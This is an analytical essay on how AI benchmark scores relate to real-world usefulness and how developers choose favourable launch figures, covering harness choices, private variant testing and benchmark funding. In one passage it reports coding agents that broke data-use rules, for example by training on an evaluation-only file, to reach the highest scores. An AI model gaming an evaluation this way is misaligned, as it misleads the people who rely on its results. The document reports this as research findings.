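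These studies also come closest to a direct test of whether a better benchmark score leads to more work getting done. Claude Opus 4.5, which many programmers considered a large advance, came out in November 2025, while both teams were collecting data. Demirer et al. found that the gain in commits among early users of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, rose sharply after the release. He et al., however, found that AI users gained no more than non-users after any of three model releases.

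The positive result deserves more weight. By the last of those releases, only 36 developers in He and colleagues' sample were still working without AI, so the comparison could easily have missed a real gain. It also left out any improvement that reached all developers in the same month. Demirer and colleagues' estimate, by contrast, can include the effects of other changes that happened during the year. But they found no similar rise among users of an early code-completion tool whose model had stayed the same, which suggests that the better model caused at least part of the rise.

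### When the user has to describe the problem

Programmers usually know how to describe a fault, but patients often don't know which of their symptoms matter. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 UK adults were asked to imagine facing one of ten medical problems at home. They had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

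The models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. The models alone chose the right action 56.3% of the time, while their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

Correct answers got lost at two points in the conversations. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, partly because users left out information. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 began with incomplete information. Many users then failed to recognise the right suggestion. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct, and people without medical training had to choose among them.

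The models' ranking also changed. Command R+ was the weakest of the three when working alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversations with users, though the differences in those conversations could be due to chance. Bean and colleagues also gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores had little relation to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right.

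All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details, which is a large part of a doctor's job. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a 1975 study in which doctors made a diagnosis after only reading the referral letter and talking to the patient. That diagnosis agreed with the final one for 66 of 80 patients. A model answering an exam question doesn't have to gather the facts that matter, because the question's author has already picked them out.

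Newer products still have some problems. The same article cites a 2026 evaluation of ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's service for medical questions. In more than half of the emergencies, the service advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.

Trained users have had mixed results. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises trials in which doctors given GPT-4 did not diagnose significantly better than doctors with their usual resources, even though GPT-4 did well alone. In a later trial, GPT-4 improved doctors' decisions about treatment and care but made them slower. Analyses that pool many such studies find that clinicians do better on average with a language model than without one, though results vary widely between studies.

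The gain can also be large. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a trial with 68 students. Those who used a language model chose the correct main diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for the others. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right and none of those without. Medical students probably find it easier than the Oxford participants did to describe a case and judge the reply, and they could not have diagnosed the rare disease by themselves.

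### From written answers to laboratory results

By 2025, leading models outscored experts on written tests about planning and troubleshooting experiments. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such knowledge could help beginners do laboratory work. Over eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks representing the main stages of producing a virus. About half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, while the others could use only the internet.

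Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a benefit even if AI had doubled the odds of success.

Other results from the same trial are more favourable to AI. Participants with AI grew cells successfully in 68.8% of cases, against 55.3% for the others, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. They also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to a large benefit, but not with AI turning most beginners into experts.

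This is partly because laboratory work requires skills that are hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to handle a sample without contaminating it. The models also made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot, such as giving wrong DNA sequences. And 40% of the people with AI never used its ability to examine photographs.

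The participants used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all from mid-2025. Hong and colleagues note that newer systems designed for biology make fewer errors with sequences. Such systems could remove sequence errors as an obstacle without making anyone better at handling cells.

### Why a small gain in score can matter greatly

Usefulness can rise much faster than a benchmark score. Suppose a job has 20 steps, one mistake ruins the result, and mistakes are independent of one another. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of completing the whole job correctly. At 99% per step, the chance is 82%.

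| Success rate per step | Success rate for a 20-step job |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

An agent that improves from 80% to 90% still fails seven jobs in eight, while an improvement from 95% to 99% more than doubles the number of finished jobs. A reader who judges improvements by percentage points would wrongly rank the ten-point gain above the four-point gain.

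Real jobs don't follow the table exactly. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, which makes long jobs easier than the calculation implies. A benchmark score also isn't a success rate per step, because a single SWE-bench task involves many steps. But the general pattern holds wherever errors accumulate, and it means the most valuable gains may come near the top of the scale, where faulty tasks and saturation make benchmarks least reliable.

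Checking can produce a similar jump. If someone has to read every result, cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% saves little time, because reading takes just as long. Once errors are rare enough that occasional checks are sufficient, most of that time is saved at once. How rare they must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so a score that is good enough for draft emails may not be good enough for prescriptions.

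### Evidence that scores do track usefulness

The case for benchmarks is stronger when it rests on many of them. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, even tests of quite different skills. Epoch AI relies on this pattern to combine the results of many benchmarks into one scale, its Capabilities Index. Epoch assigns each model a level of ability and each benchmark a level of difficulty, choosing the values that best fit the known scores. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, up from 169. The best score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

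Memorised answers or a favourable harness can distort one score, but they are less likely to distort dozens in the same direction. The index is therefore a better guide to overall progress than any single score announced at a model's launch, but it doesn't measure how much work a model will save. Most benchmarks supply a clear task and all the necessary information, so scores could rise together without models improving as much at work where the task is unclear or information is missing.

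Researchers have built tests from paid work to close this gap. For GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs. Other professionals then compared the models' results with human ones without knowing which was which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work to be as good as the human's or better in just under half of the comparisons. The Remote Labor Index, from Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, uses complete freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. When it appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects to a standard a client would accept.

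Both tests use tasks that people do for money, and they came out within weeks of each other, yet a reader of one would conclude that AI was close to replacing professionals and a reader of the other that it could replace almost none. The tests probably differ mainly in the size and form of their tasks. A GDPval task comes with instructions and reference files and requires one piece of work, whereas a freelance project can take days and involve many files that have to fit together. Today's models are much stronger than those of 2025, so neither figure describes them, but a buyer still has to ask whether a test's tasks resemble the job. METR suspects that the gap it found between automatic tests and maintainers' judgments would also appear on GDPval-AA, a version of GDPval with automatic grading.

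Some of the best recent evidence of useful work comes from AI companies. Epoch AI examined the public repository for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and asked three AI models to estimate how long an experienced engineer would need to reproduce each change without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor made changes that would take an engineer more than 24 hours by these estimates. The estimates could be too high, but a constant error would not explain why the share is growing.

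*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reports a similar rise on research tasks that the company's staff had handed to agents. In October, the agents completed without help an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Benchmark scores also rose quickly over those seven months. The doubling on real work is hard to reconcile with the view that higher scores come only from better test preparation.

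The figures are limited because staff choose which tasks to hand over and may have learned to pick those that suit an agent. Another OpenAI figure, from September, is easier to misread. The company counted 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

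The success rate also varied widely with the type of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring model training, but in only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs models for customers. A company that wanted an agent to write such code would learn very little from the 46% average.

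## How one favourable number is chosen for a launch

A developer announcing a model has many results to choose from. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for a model it released in 2026, lists about 40 results in its tables. The opening paragraphs highlight three: 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, 99.9% on a reasoning test called ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on a hacking test called ExploitBench. The page also has less flattering results, such as fourth place among the six models shown on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Yet it introduces Astra as the most intelligent model in the world.

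A developer can get an impressive headline score without falsifying anything, because it chooses which harness to use, which version of the model to test, which tests to report and which rivals to show beside the result. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between two competing models.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The score compares the number of actions the model needed with a human baseline, whereas most percentages in launch posts are the share of tasks completed. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

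ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI-3 test, reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", a harness that uses features OpenAI built for the model. With the standard harness, the model loses its reasoning after each move and keeps only the notes it chose to write down. The adapter preserves that reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets too long.

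There is a good case for the higher score. The adapter run cost about $19,000 and the standard one about $26,000, so OpenAI did not get the extra points by spending more. On games Astra solved both ways, the adapter used 49% fewer tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write. OpenAI's customers can use the same features in their own products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, because one compares models under identical conditions and the other measures how well a model works with its developer's own tools.

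The comparison with other models is harder to defend. OpenAI's launch table puts Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Sol's 7.8% came from the official harness, as The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* had reported, while Astra's score came from a different one. With the official harness for both, Astra leads Sol by 55 points instead of 92. OpenAI had already shown that changing two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, so it knew how much the setup mattered.

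A footnote on the launch page says that Astra ran with OpenAI's own harness and two changed settings, but it omits the 62.7%. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the comparison and admits that the outlet had repeated it without the caveat.

The choice of harness can decide which company is ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with an adapter, according to an ARC Prize statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher than Astra with the standard harness, at 79%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. But its score on ARC Prize's *Results* page, evidently achieved with an adapter, is 97.7%, lower than Astra's 100%.

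| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's own features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (public games only) | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |

Anthropic and OpenAI can both truthfully say that their own model leads, Anthropic by about nine points and OpenAI by two. The two-point lead is weak evidence because both scores are close to the maximum. All four models improved greatly with the extra features, so a buyer who plans to use them has little reason to prefer the standard figure.

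Developers also choose how long a model reasons before it acts, a setting called effort. OpenAI states on its launch page that it reports the highest score at any effort. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% at low effort and 62.7% at the maximum, so a customer who picks a low setting for faster answers may get much weaker performance. With the adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. The best score came from the "high" setting rather than the maximum, which suggests that the order is due to chance.

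### Rivals tested in a different way

Google's chief executive said in December 2023 that Gemini had scored 90.0% on MMLU, but that score depended on an unusual way of answering. According to Google's technical report on Gemini, the model produced 32 answers to each question, and the most common answer counted if enough of them agreed. Otherwise, the model gave a single answer in the ordinary way. GPT-4 scored 87.3% by this method, 2.7 points behind Gemini. With the more usual method, in which a model sees five example questions and answers once, Gemini scored 83.7%, 2.7 points behind GPT-4's 86.4%.

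OpenAI gained a smaller advantage in 2024, as Chan's July article *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* explains. The company reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when prompted to reason step by step, but the other models in the comparison had answered without this prompt. Under their conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. OpenAI's caption mentioned the prompt but did not make clear that the other models had gone without it.

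A developer can also compare its model with an outdated version of a rival. When Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in 2024, it compared the model with GPT-4 using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier, although OpenAI had since released a better version, GPT-4 Turbo. Chan found that GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks for which both had scores. He still considered Anthropic's choice reasonable, because outsiders can't easily tell which version to use, and in his experience Opus was slightly better than any GPT-4 model.

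Scores reported under the same benchmark name sometimes come from different tests. When Anthropic tested Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version of the desktop-computer benchmark, it changed some tasks and part of the grading. OpenAI explains this in a footnote on its GPT-6 Astra launch page and gives Claude scores from the official settings instead. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the changes, since other benchmarks contain many faulty tasks. But someone who copies one score from each company's page would be comparing results from two different tests.

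### How large a lead has to be

Even under identical conditions, one model can come first by luck. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. If two such models take separate tests of this size, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √(1.8² + 1.8²), or about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% criterion, the gap must be about twice that, five points or 25 tasks, before chance is an unlikely explanation.

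Many launch announcements feature much smaller leads. Willison (2026) lists the common-harness results for SWE-bench Verified in *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update*. The first seven models scored between 72.8% and 76.8%, a range too narrow for this calculation to separate the first from the seventh. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.2 points higher than its successor, Opus 4.6, a difference of six tasks.

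Because all the models took the same tasks, two models can be compared more precisely by counting only the tasks that one solved and the other failed. The remaining tasks don't help to show which model is better. Suppose two models disagree on 50 of the 500 tasks. If they are equally good, each should win about 25 of these, and chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 32 to 18. That split is a difference of 14 tasks, or 2.8 points, so this method reduces the lead needed to tell the models apart from five points to just under three. If they disagree on 100 tasks, the lead needed is about four points.

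This calculation requires each model's result on every task, which a launch table doesn't contain. A reader with only two percentages has to use the wider margin or treat a lead of two or three points as a tie.

The same model can also get different scores on the same tasks, because its output varies between attempts. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, 2026) cites an experiment in which Bjarnason and colleagues ran six agent configurations ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. A configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. They estimate that detecting a real improvement of two points takes about nine runs, and detecting one of a single point takes about 36. A developer's average over many runs is more reliable than its score from a single run, but the two look the same in a headline.

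### The best of 27

On LM Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a chess-style rating. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it announced a rating of 1417 for Llama 4 Maverick, enough for second place. Meta had earned this rating with an experimental version tuned for conversation, which was different from the one people could download. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when LM Arena added it.

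Meta's announcement mentioned an "experimental chat version", but people who saw only the leaderboard had little reason to suspect that the second-ranked chatbot was unavailable to them. LM Arena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and changed its rules. Tuning a model for conversation is legitimate, and Meta could have avoided the problem by releasing the version it had tested.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta also tested 27 variants privately on LM Arena in the months before the launch. LM Arena allowed some developers to test several models anonymously and publish only the results they wanted. The researchers, some of whom worked for Meta's competitor Cohere, also submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies received ratings 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them.

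Choosing the best of many results raises the score even if no variant is better than another. Suppose 27 variants would all solve 80% of tasks in the long run, and the developer tests each one on a separate set of 500 tasks. The scores will vary by chance, and the highest of 27 independent results is on average about two standard errors, or 3.6 points, above the true value. The developer can therefore expect to publish a score of about 83.6% for a model that is no better than the other 26.

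The gain is smaller if all the variants take the same 500 tasks, because an easy set helps them all equally. If each pair of variants gets different results on 50 tasks, as in the earlier example, choosing the highest score adds about two points. On LM Arena, each variant receives its own questions and votes, so it is more realistic to assume independent results.

This calculation covers only luck. Variants usually differ in quality as well, and a developer that tests 27 and releases the best one is doing ordinary product development. The advantage from luck disappears if the developer tests the winner again on new tasks and publishes that result. LM Arena replied to the paper that a released model keeps collecting votes, so an advantage from lucky early votes shrinks. The risk to readers is greatest on launch day, when the press reports the score and few new votes have arrived.

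Selection can also favour runs that broke the rules. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka asked coding agents to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late, and repeated the task 312 times. In ten runs, the agent's program broke the rules on using data, for example by learning from a file meant only for evaluation. The seven highest scores came from these ten runs. Without the ten runs, the best score fell from 0.83 to 0.77, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A company that published its best run without reading the code would have advertised a score obtained by breaking the rules.

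### The chatbot customers use

Developers and researchers usually test a model through its application programming interface (API), which lets software send it questions directly. Most people use a chatbot, where the company adds hidden instructions and software between the user and the model. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference by sending identical questions to both. The study tested seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on nine benchmarks, five times each, between March and May 2026.

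All seven systems scored lower as chatbots than through the API, by an average of 3.4 percentage points. The gap ranged from 1.9 points for one version of Gemini to 4.6 for GPT 5.4 Thinking. The chatbots were also slightly less consistent when they answered the same question again.

Some individual differences were much larger than the averages. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning about sentences, GPT 5.4 Thinking scored 19 points lower as a chatbot than through the API. On some other combinations of model and benchmark, the chatbot scored higher. The rankings also changed. On a test of social bias, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant by 1.3 points through the API but lost by 3.1 points in the chatbot. Across the nine benchmarks, the correlation between the API and chatbot rankings averaged 0.52. It was 0.96 on a test where scores ranged from about 12% to 63%, but only 0.11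 on MMLU, where all the systems scored within about four points of one another.

Wang and colleagues could not find the cause of the accuracy gap between the chatbot and the API. When they added publicly circulated versions of the chatbot's hidden instructions to the API questions, the answers became less consistent, much like the chatbot's, but the gap barely changed. The companies may also have been running slightly different models behind the two interfaces, which outsiders cannot check.

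The researchers switched off web search and other tools where they could, and told Gemini not to search, so the study doesn't show that the complete product is worse than the advertised model. A customer with a factual question would often benefit from these features. The average gap is too small to matter for most purchases, but when two products are only a few points apart, the chatbots may rank in the opposite order to the published scores. OpenAI warns in a note below the tables on its GPT-6 Astra launch page that the test results may differ slightly from those of ChatGPT.

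### Tests that outsiders cannot take

A developer that does not like the available tests can write its own. For the launch of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, OpenAI reported 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", up from 68.5% for its previous model. Ganhotra points out that the announcement gave no results for other companies' models and no information about the tasks or how OpenAI had checked them. He also found that Anthropic reported Claude Opus 4.7's results on an internal coding evaluation and compared them only with those of its own earlier model, and that Cursor, which makes a code editor, promoted a model with scores on its own CursorBench.

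Without the number of tasks, readers cannot tell whether an improvement is larger than chance alone would produce. If Expert-SWE had 100 tasks, the standard error of the new score would be 4.4 points, nearly as large as the gain. With 1,000 tasks it would be 1.4 points, and the gain would probably be real.

Secrecy also protects a test from contamination, and OpenAI used it for this purpose on the launch page for GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because models might have read about those flaws, OpenAI built another version from flaws discovered between June and August 2026. On the new version, Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

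Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop in score, because the new flaws may have been harder to exploit or the grading stricter. Both results are also impressive, since Astra found two previously unknown flaws during the test. But OpenAI put the 100% in the opening paragraphs and the 39.0% in a table much further down. Astra scored lower on the internal test than on the public one, which is evidence against the idea that companies write their own tests only to get higher scores.

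Developers can also leave a test out. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* notes that the launch materials had no result for GDPval, OpenAI's own test of professional work. The omission was odd because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra as the beginning of artificial general intelligence, which the company defines in terms of economically valuable work. The omission doesn't prove that the score was bad. OpenAI may have been replacing the test, as Mowshowitz's list of charts from the GPT-6.2 launch about two months later seems to include an internal second version.

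A developer may leave out part of a test. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI reported 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, slightly above the 74.5% that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.1. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had used only 477 of the 500 tasks because the other 23 did not run reliably on its own computers. If GPT-5 had failed all 23, its score would have been 71.5%. It would probably have solved some of them, but it would have needed to solve about 15 to match Claude's score. The 0.4-point lead was also far too small to show which model was better.

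### Charts

In OpenAI's live presentation of GPT-5, a widely mocked bar chart showed SWE-bench Verified scores for three models. The bar for the company's older model o3, labelled 69.1%, was the same height as the one for GPT-4o, labelled 30.8%. It was also shorter than the part of GPT-5's bar labelled 52.8%, the score without extended reasoning. Drawn to scale, o3's bar would have been 92% as tall as GPT-5's full bar. The chart made a small improvement over o3 look huge to viewers who looked at the bars instead of the labels.

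The evidence points to carelessness. OpenAI's written announcement had the correct chart, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, soon called the mistake a "mega chart screwup". Another chart in the presentation had an error that made GPT-5 look worse, which would be unlikely if the company were trying to mislead viewers. That chart showed GPT-5 with a deception rate of 50.0% on a coding test, higher than o3's 47.4%, while the written announcement gave GPT-5's rate as 16.5%.

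An accurate chart can still give a one-sided picture. At the launch of GPT-6.2, OpenAI plotted scores against cost. Most of the charts showed its models reaching about the same maximum scores as Anthropic's at a much lower price, which is useful to a buyer. Mowshowitz calls the charts "somewhat selected" to favour OpenAI and considers the first the most extreme, because it includes Claude Fable 5.2 at its most expensive setting. Some charts showed only OpenAI's models. OpenAI did make the remaining charts available on the same page.

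### When selection becomes deceptive

Disclosure is the most useful way to distinguish between reporting choices, because a careful reader can correct for a choice that the developer reveals. For example, a reader told that GPT-5 was tested on 477 of 500 tasks can work out the lowest possible score on all 500. But if a developer publishes the best of 27 private results without mentioning the other 26, readers cannot make this kind of correction. The undisclosed choice does more harm, though the developer's motives may be the same in both cases.

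A footnote is often not enough. Chan observes that the specific claims in launch posts are almost always correct even when the headline is misleading, and he thinks exaggeration is not necessarily deliberate, because measuring a model well is difficult. This fits most of the cases here, but an accurate statement can still mislead if the table or chart that people share omits the qualification. Even The Next Web's journalists, who write about AI for a living, repeated the 99.9% comparison without its caveat.

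Whether customers can get what the developer tested matters as much. OpenAI sells the features that raised Astra's score, so customers can use the system that scored 99.9%. Meta took second place on LM Arena with a model that the public could not download. Of the cases here, this one comes closest to deception, even though Meta mentioned the experimental version in its announcement.

A better harness is part of a better product, so a rule that allowed only standard harnesses would hide real progress. The fairest solution is the one ARC Prize adopted, which is to list both scores in the same table and give every company the same choice. OpenAI could have shown both scores for GPT-6 Astra by adding 62.7% next to the 99.9%.

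## Why developers and test makers favour headline scores

Developers, journalists, buyers and test makers all have reasons to prefer a single score, even if none of them wants to deceive anyone. A high score helps developers win customers and investors. Journalists want a ranking they can report in one sentence, and buyers have too many products to try them all. Test makers often depend on AI developers for money.

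### Buyers who need a shortlist

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 15 industries and interviewed more than two dozen corporate buyers. Its report, *How 100 Enterprise CIOs Are Building and Buying Gen AI in 2025* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), found that companies increasingly use external benchmarks such as LM Arena as a first filter when choosing models. One buyer said "you still need to assess yourself", and companies then try the remaining models on their own tasks and ask employees for their opinions.

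A benchmark score is worth a lot to a developer even if it only gets the model onto a buyer's shortlist. Suppose a company has time to try only three of twelve models and picks the three with the highest scores. It won't try the fourth, even if that model scored just one point below the third and would have done better on the company's own work. A small lead can therefore benefit a developer even when buyers know that benchmarks are imperfect and test carefully.

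The buyers also weighed scores against other considerations. Security and cost had become more important to them since the previous year's survey, and one said that "for most tasks, all the models perform well enough now". Some bought ChatGPT because their employees already liked it. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026) describes a follow-up survey of 100 senior executives at large companies, in which 65% preferred established suppliers when they had the choice.

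Andreessen Horowitz discloses in the follow-up that it invests in OpenAI. It also warns that the 2026 respondents were not a random sample and may have more experience with AI than most companies. Less experienced buyers may run fewer trials of their own and rely more on published scores.

### What developers and journalists gain

Customers pay for better models. In the 2026 survey, 75% of Anthropic's customers were using its newest models, Sonnet 4.5 or Opus 4.5, and executives often gave rapid improvement as their reason for adopting the company's products. A benchmark score is the quickest way for a developer with a better model to tell customers about it.

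Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, write that laboratories with record scores gain downloads, citations and public trust. According to The Decoder, benchmark results are also crucial for attracting investment. A reputation for leading the field presumably helps with hiring too, though there is less evidence for this.

A company that reports its scores cautiously is at a disadvantage if its competitors do not. Suppose two developers have equally good models. One publishes its average score over many runs, 80%, and the other publishes the score from its best run, 83%. Most readers will conclude that the second model is better, so the first developer has a reason to publish its best run next time. Neither developer gains by being the only one to report averages, although both would lose little if they switched together.

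Journalists have to turn dozens of results into a short article, and a new winner makes a better story than a tie. In May 2026 the startup Datacurve released DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with 113 tasks. VentureBeat reported that older tests had given buyers a "comforting but misleading story" that the top models were about equal. It named OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the clear leader with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model. That lead is about 18 tasks, which chance would not easily produce. But a test that confirmed the existing order would probably have received less coverage, so the maker of a new test benefits when its results overturn a ranking.

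### Who paid for FrontierMath

Some test makers take money from the companies whose models they test. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, compare this to credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned fees from the issuers whose securities they rated. The best-documented case in AI is FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark Epoch AI announced in November 2024.

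OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath problems, which more than 60 mathematicians helped to write. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, apart from a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. Many of the mathematicians had assumed that no AI company would see their work, because they had signed confidentiality agreements and been told not to discuss the problems by email. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's role, and the first four versions of Epoch's research paper did not mention it.

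On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced its o3 model. According to The Decoder, its marketing included a bar chart showing o3 at 25.2% on FrontierMath and the previous best model at 2.0%. OpenAI had run the test itself. Around the same time, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark", but did not say that OpenAI owned the problems or could see the answers.

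That information became public in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, criticised the secrecy. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI replied that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing its funding source, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. He said that OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train models on the problems. Epoch later added that the contract had allowed it to tell the mathematicians that an AI company was paying, but that it had not done so consistently.

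Besiroglu also described a holdout set, a group of problems that OpenAI had not seen, as a safeguard. But Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that this set was still being developed. Epoch therefore had no unseen problems to check the 25.2% score with when OpenAI announced it. Glazer believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it yet.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, and OpenAI staff denied it. But a developer with access to the problems can also benefit by testing many experimental versions of a model on them and keeping the changes that raise the score, as several commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out. OpenAI's competitors could not do this because they did not have the problems.

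The secrecy about OpenAI's funding did more harm than the funding itself. Epoch had approached several other funders first, so FrontierMath might not exist without OpenAI's money. The funding also didn't make the test easy, since no earlier model, including OpenAI's own, had scored above 2.0%. But readers who thought the benchmark was independent had no reason to ask who could see the answers. Epoch has since promised to disclose such arrangements from the outset, and Our World in Data now mentions OpenAI's funding in its notes to the scores.

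OpenAI commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath and later put its score on the benchmark's hardest tier at the top of its launch page for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why good tests are scarce

Epoch had trouble finding a funder partly because most of the benefits of a good test go to people who don't pay for it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, build an economic model of this problem, starting with an equation for a benchmark score:

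score = true quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias is anything that predictably raises or lowers a model's score, such as memorised answers. Bias that is the same for every model doesn't affect their order. Validity here means how well the questions distinguish between leading models, which is narrower than construct validity. Noise is random error, and its effect grows as validity falls.

Suppose one model is truly five points better than another, their biases are equal, and random error typically moves each score by two points. The worse model will score higher about 4% of the time. If validity halves, the typical error doubles to four points, and the worse model will score higher about 19% of the time.

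Validity falls because models improve while the questions stay the same. A question helps to rank two models only if one can answer it and the other cannot, so it is most useful when its difficulty is close to the ability of the best models. If all the leading models can solve 80 of a test's 100 questions and none can solve another five, only 15 questions help to rank them. Questions provide less information if developers have seen or prepared for them. In the mathematical model, a question with an exposure of one half provides half as much information as one with no exposure.

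Replacing old questions gets more expensive as models improve, because the new ones have to be harder and fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost rises faster and faster with difficulty. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that FrontierMath cost between $400,000 and $2 million, with payments of $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumed about 1,000 problems, more than three times the number OpenAI commissioned, so the true cost may have been lower.

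In the model, private companies spend too little on validity because a better test helps buyers, regulators and researchers, but its maker receives only a fraction, α (alpha), of that value. Suppose α is one fifth and $1 million of extra checking would be worth $3 million in total. The maker would gain only $600,000, so it would not pay for the checking, even though society would be $2 million better off. With α at one fifth, the maker stops investing when another dollar would still produce five dollars of benefit.

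Esposito and Zhang then consider what happens when developers can influence the test. A company gains if a benchmark gives more weight to skills its models are good at, and it gains more when customers or regulators take the score more seriously. It can get the same effect without openly changing any weights by influencing which questions go into the test.

These conclusions follow from the model's assumptions, but the model is not evidence that those assumptions are true. Esposito and Zhang list the size of α as an open question. The assumption that harder tests require rarer experts is also doubtful for some benchmarks. On the public games of ARC-AGI-3, for example, the average human tester did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol with the standard harness, so a test that is hard for a leading model can be much easier for people. AI may also reduce the cost of checking questions. In its audit of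 SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found that AI agents could do much of the inspection that used to be too expensive at that scale.

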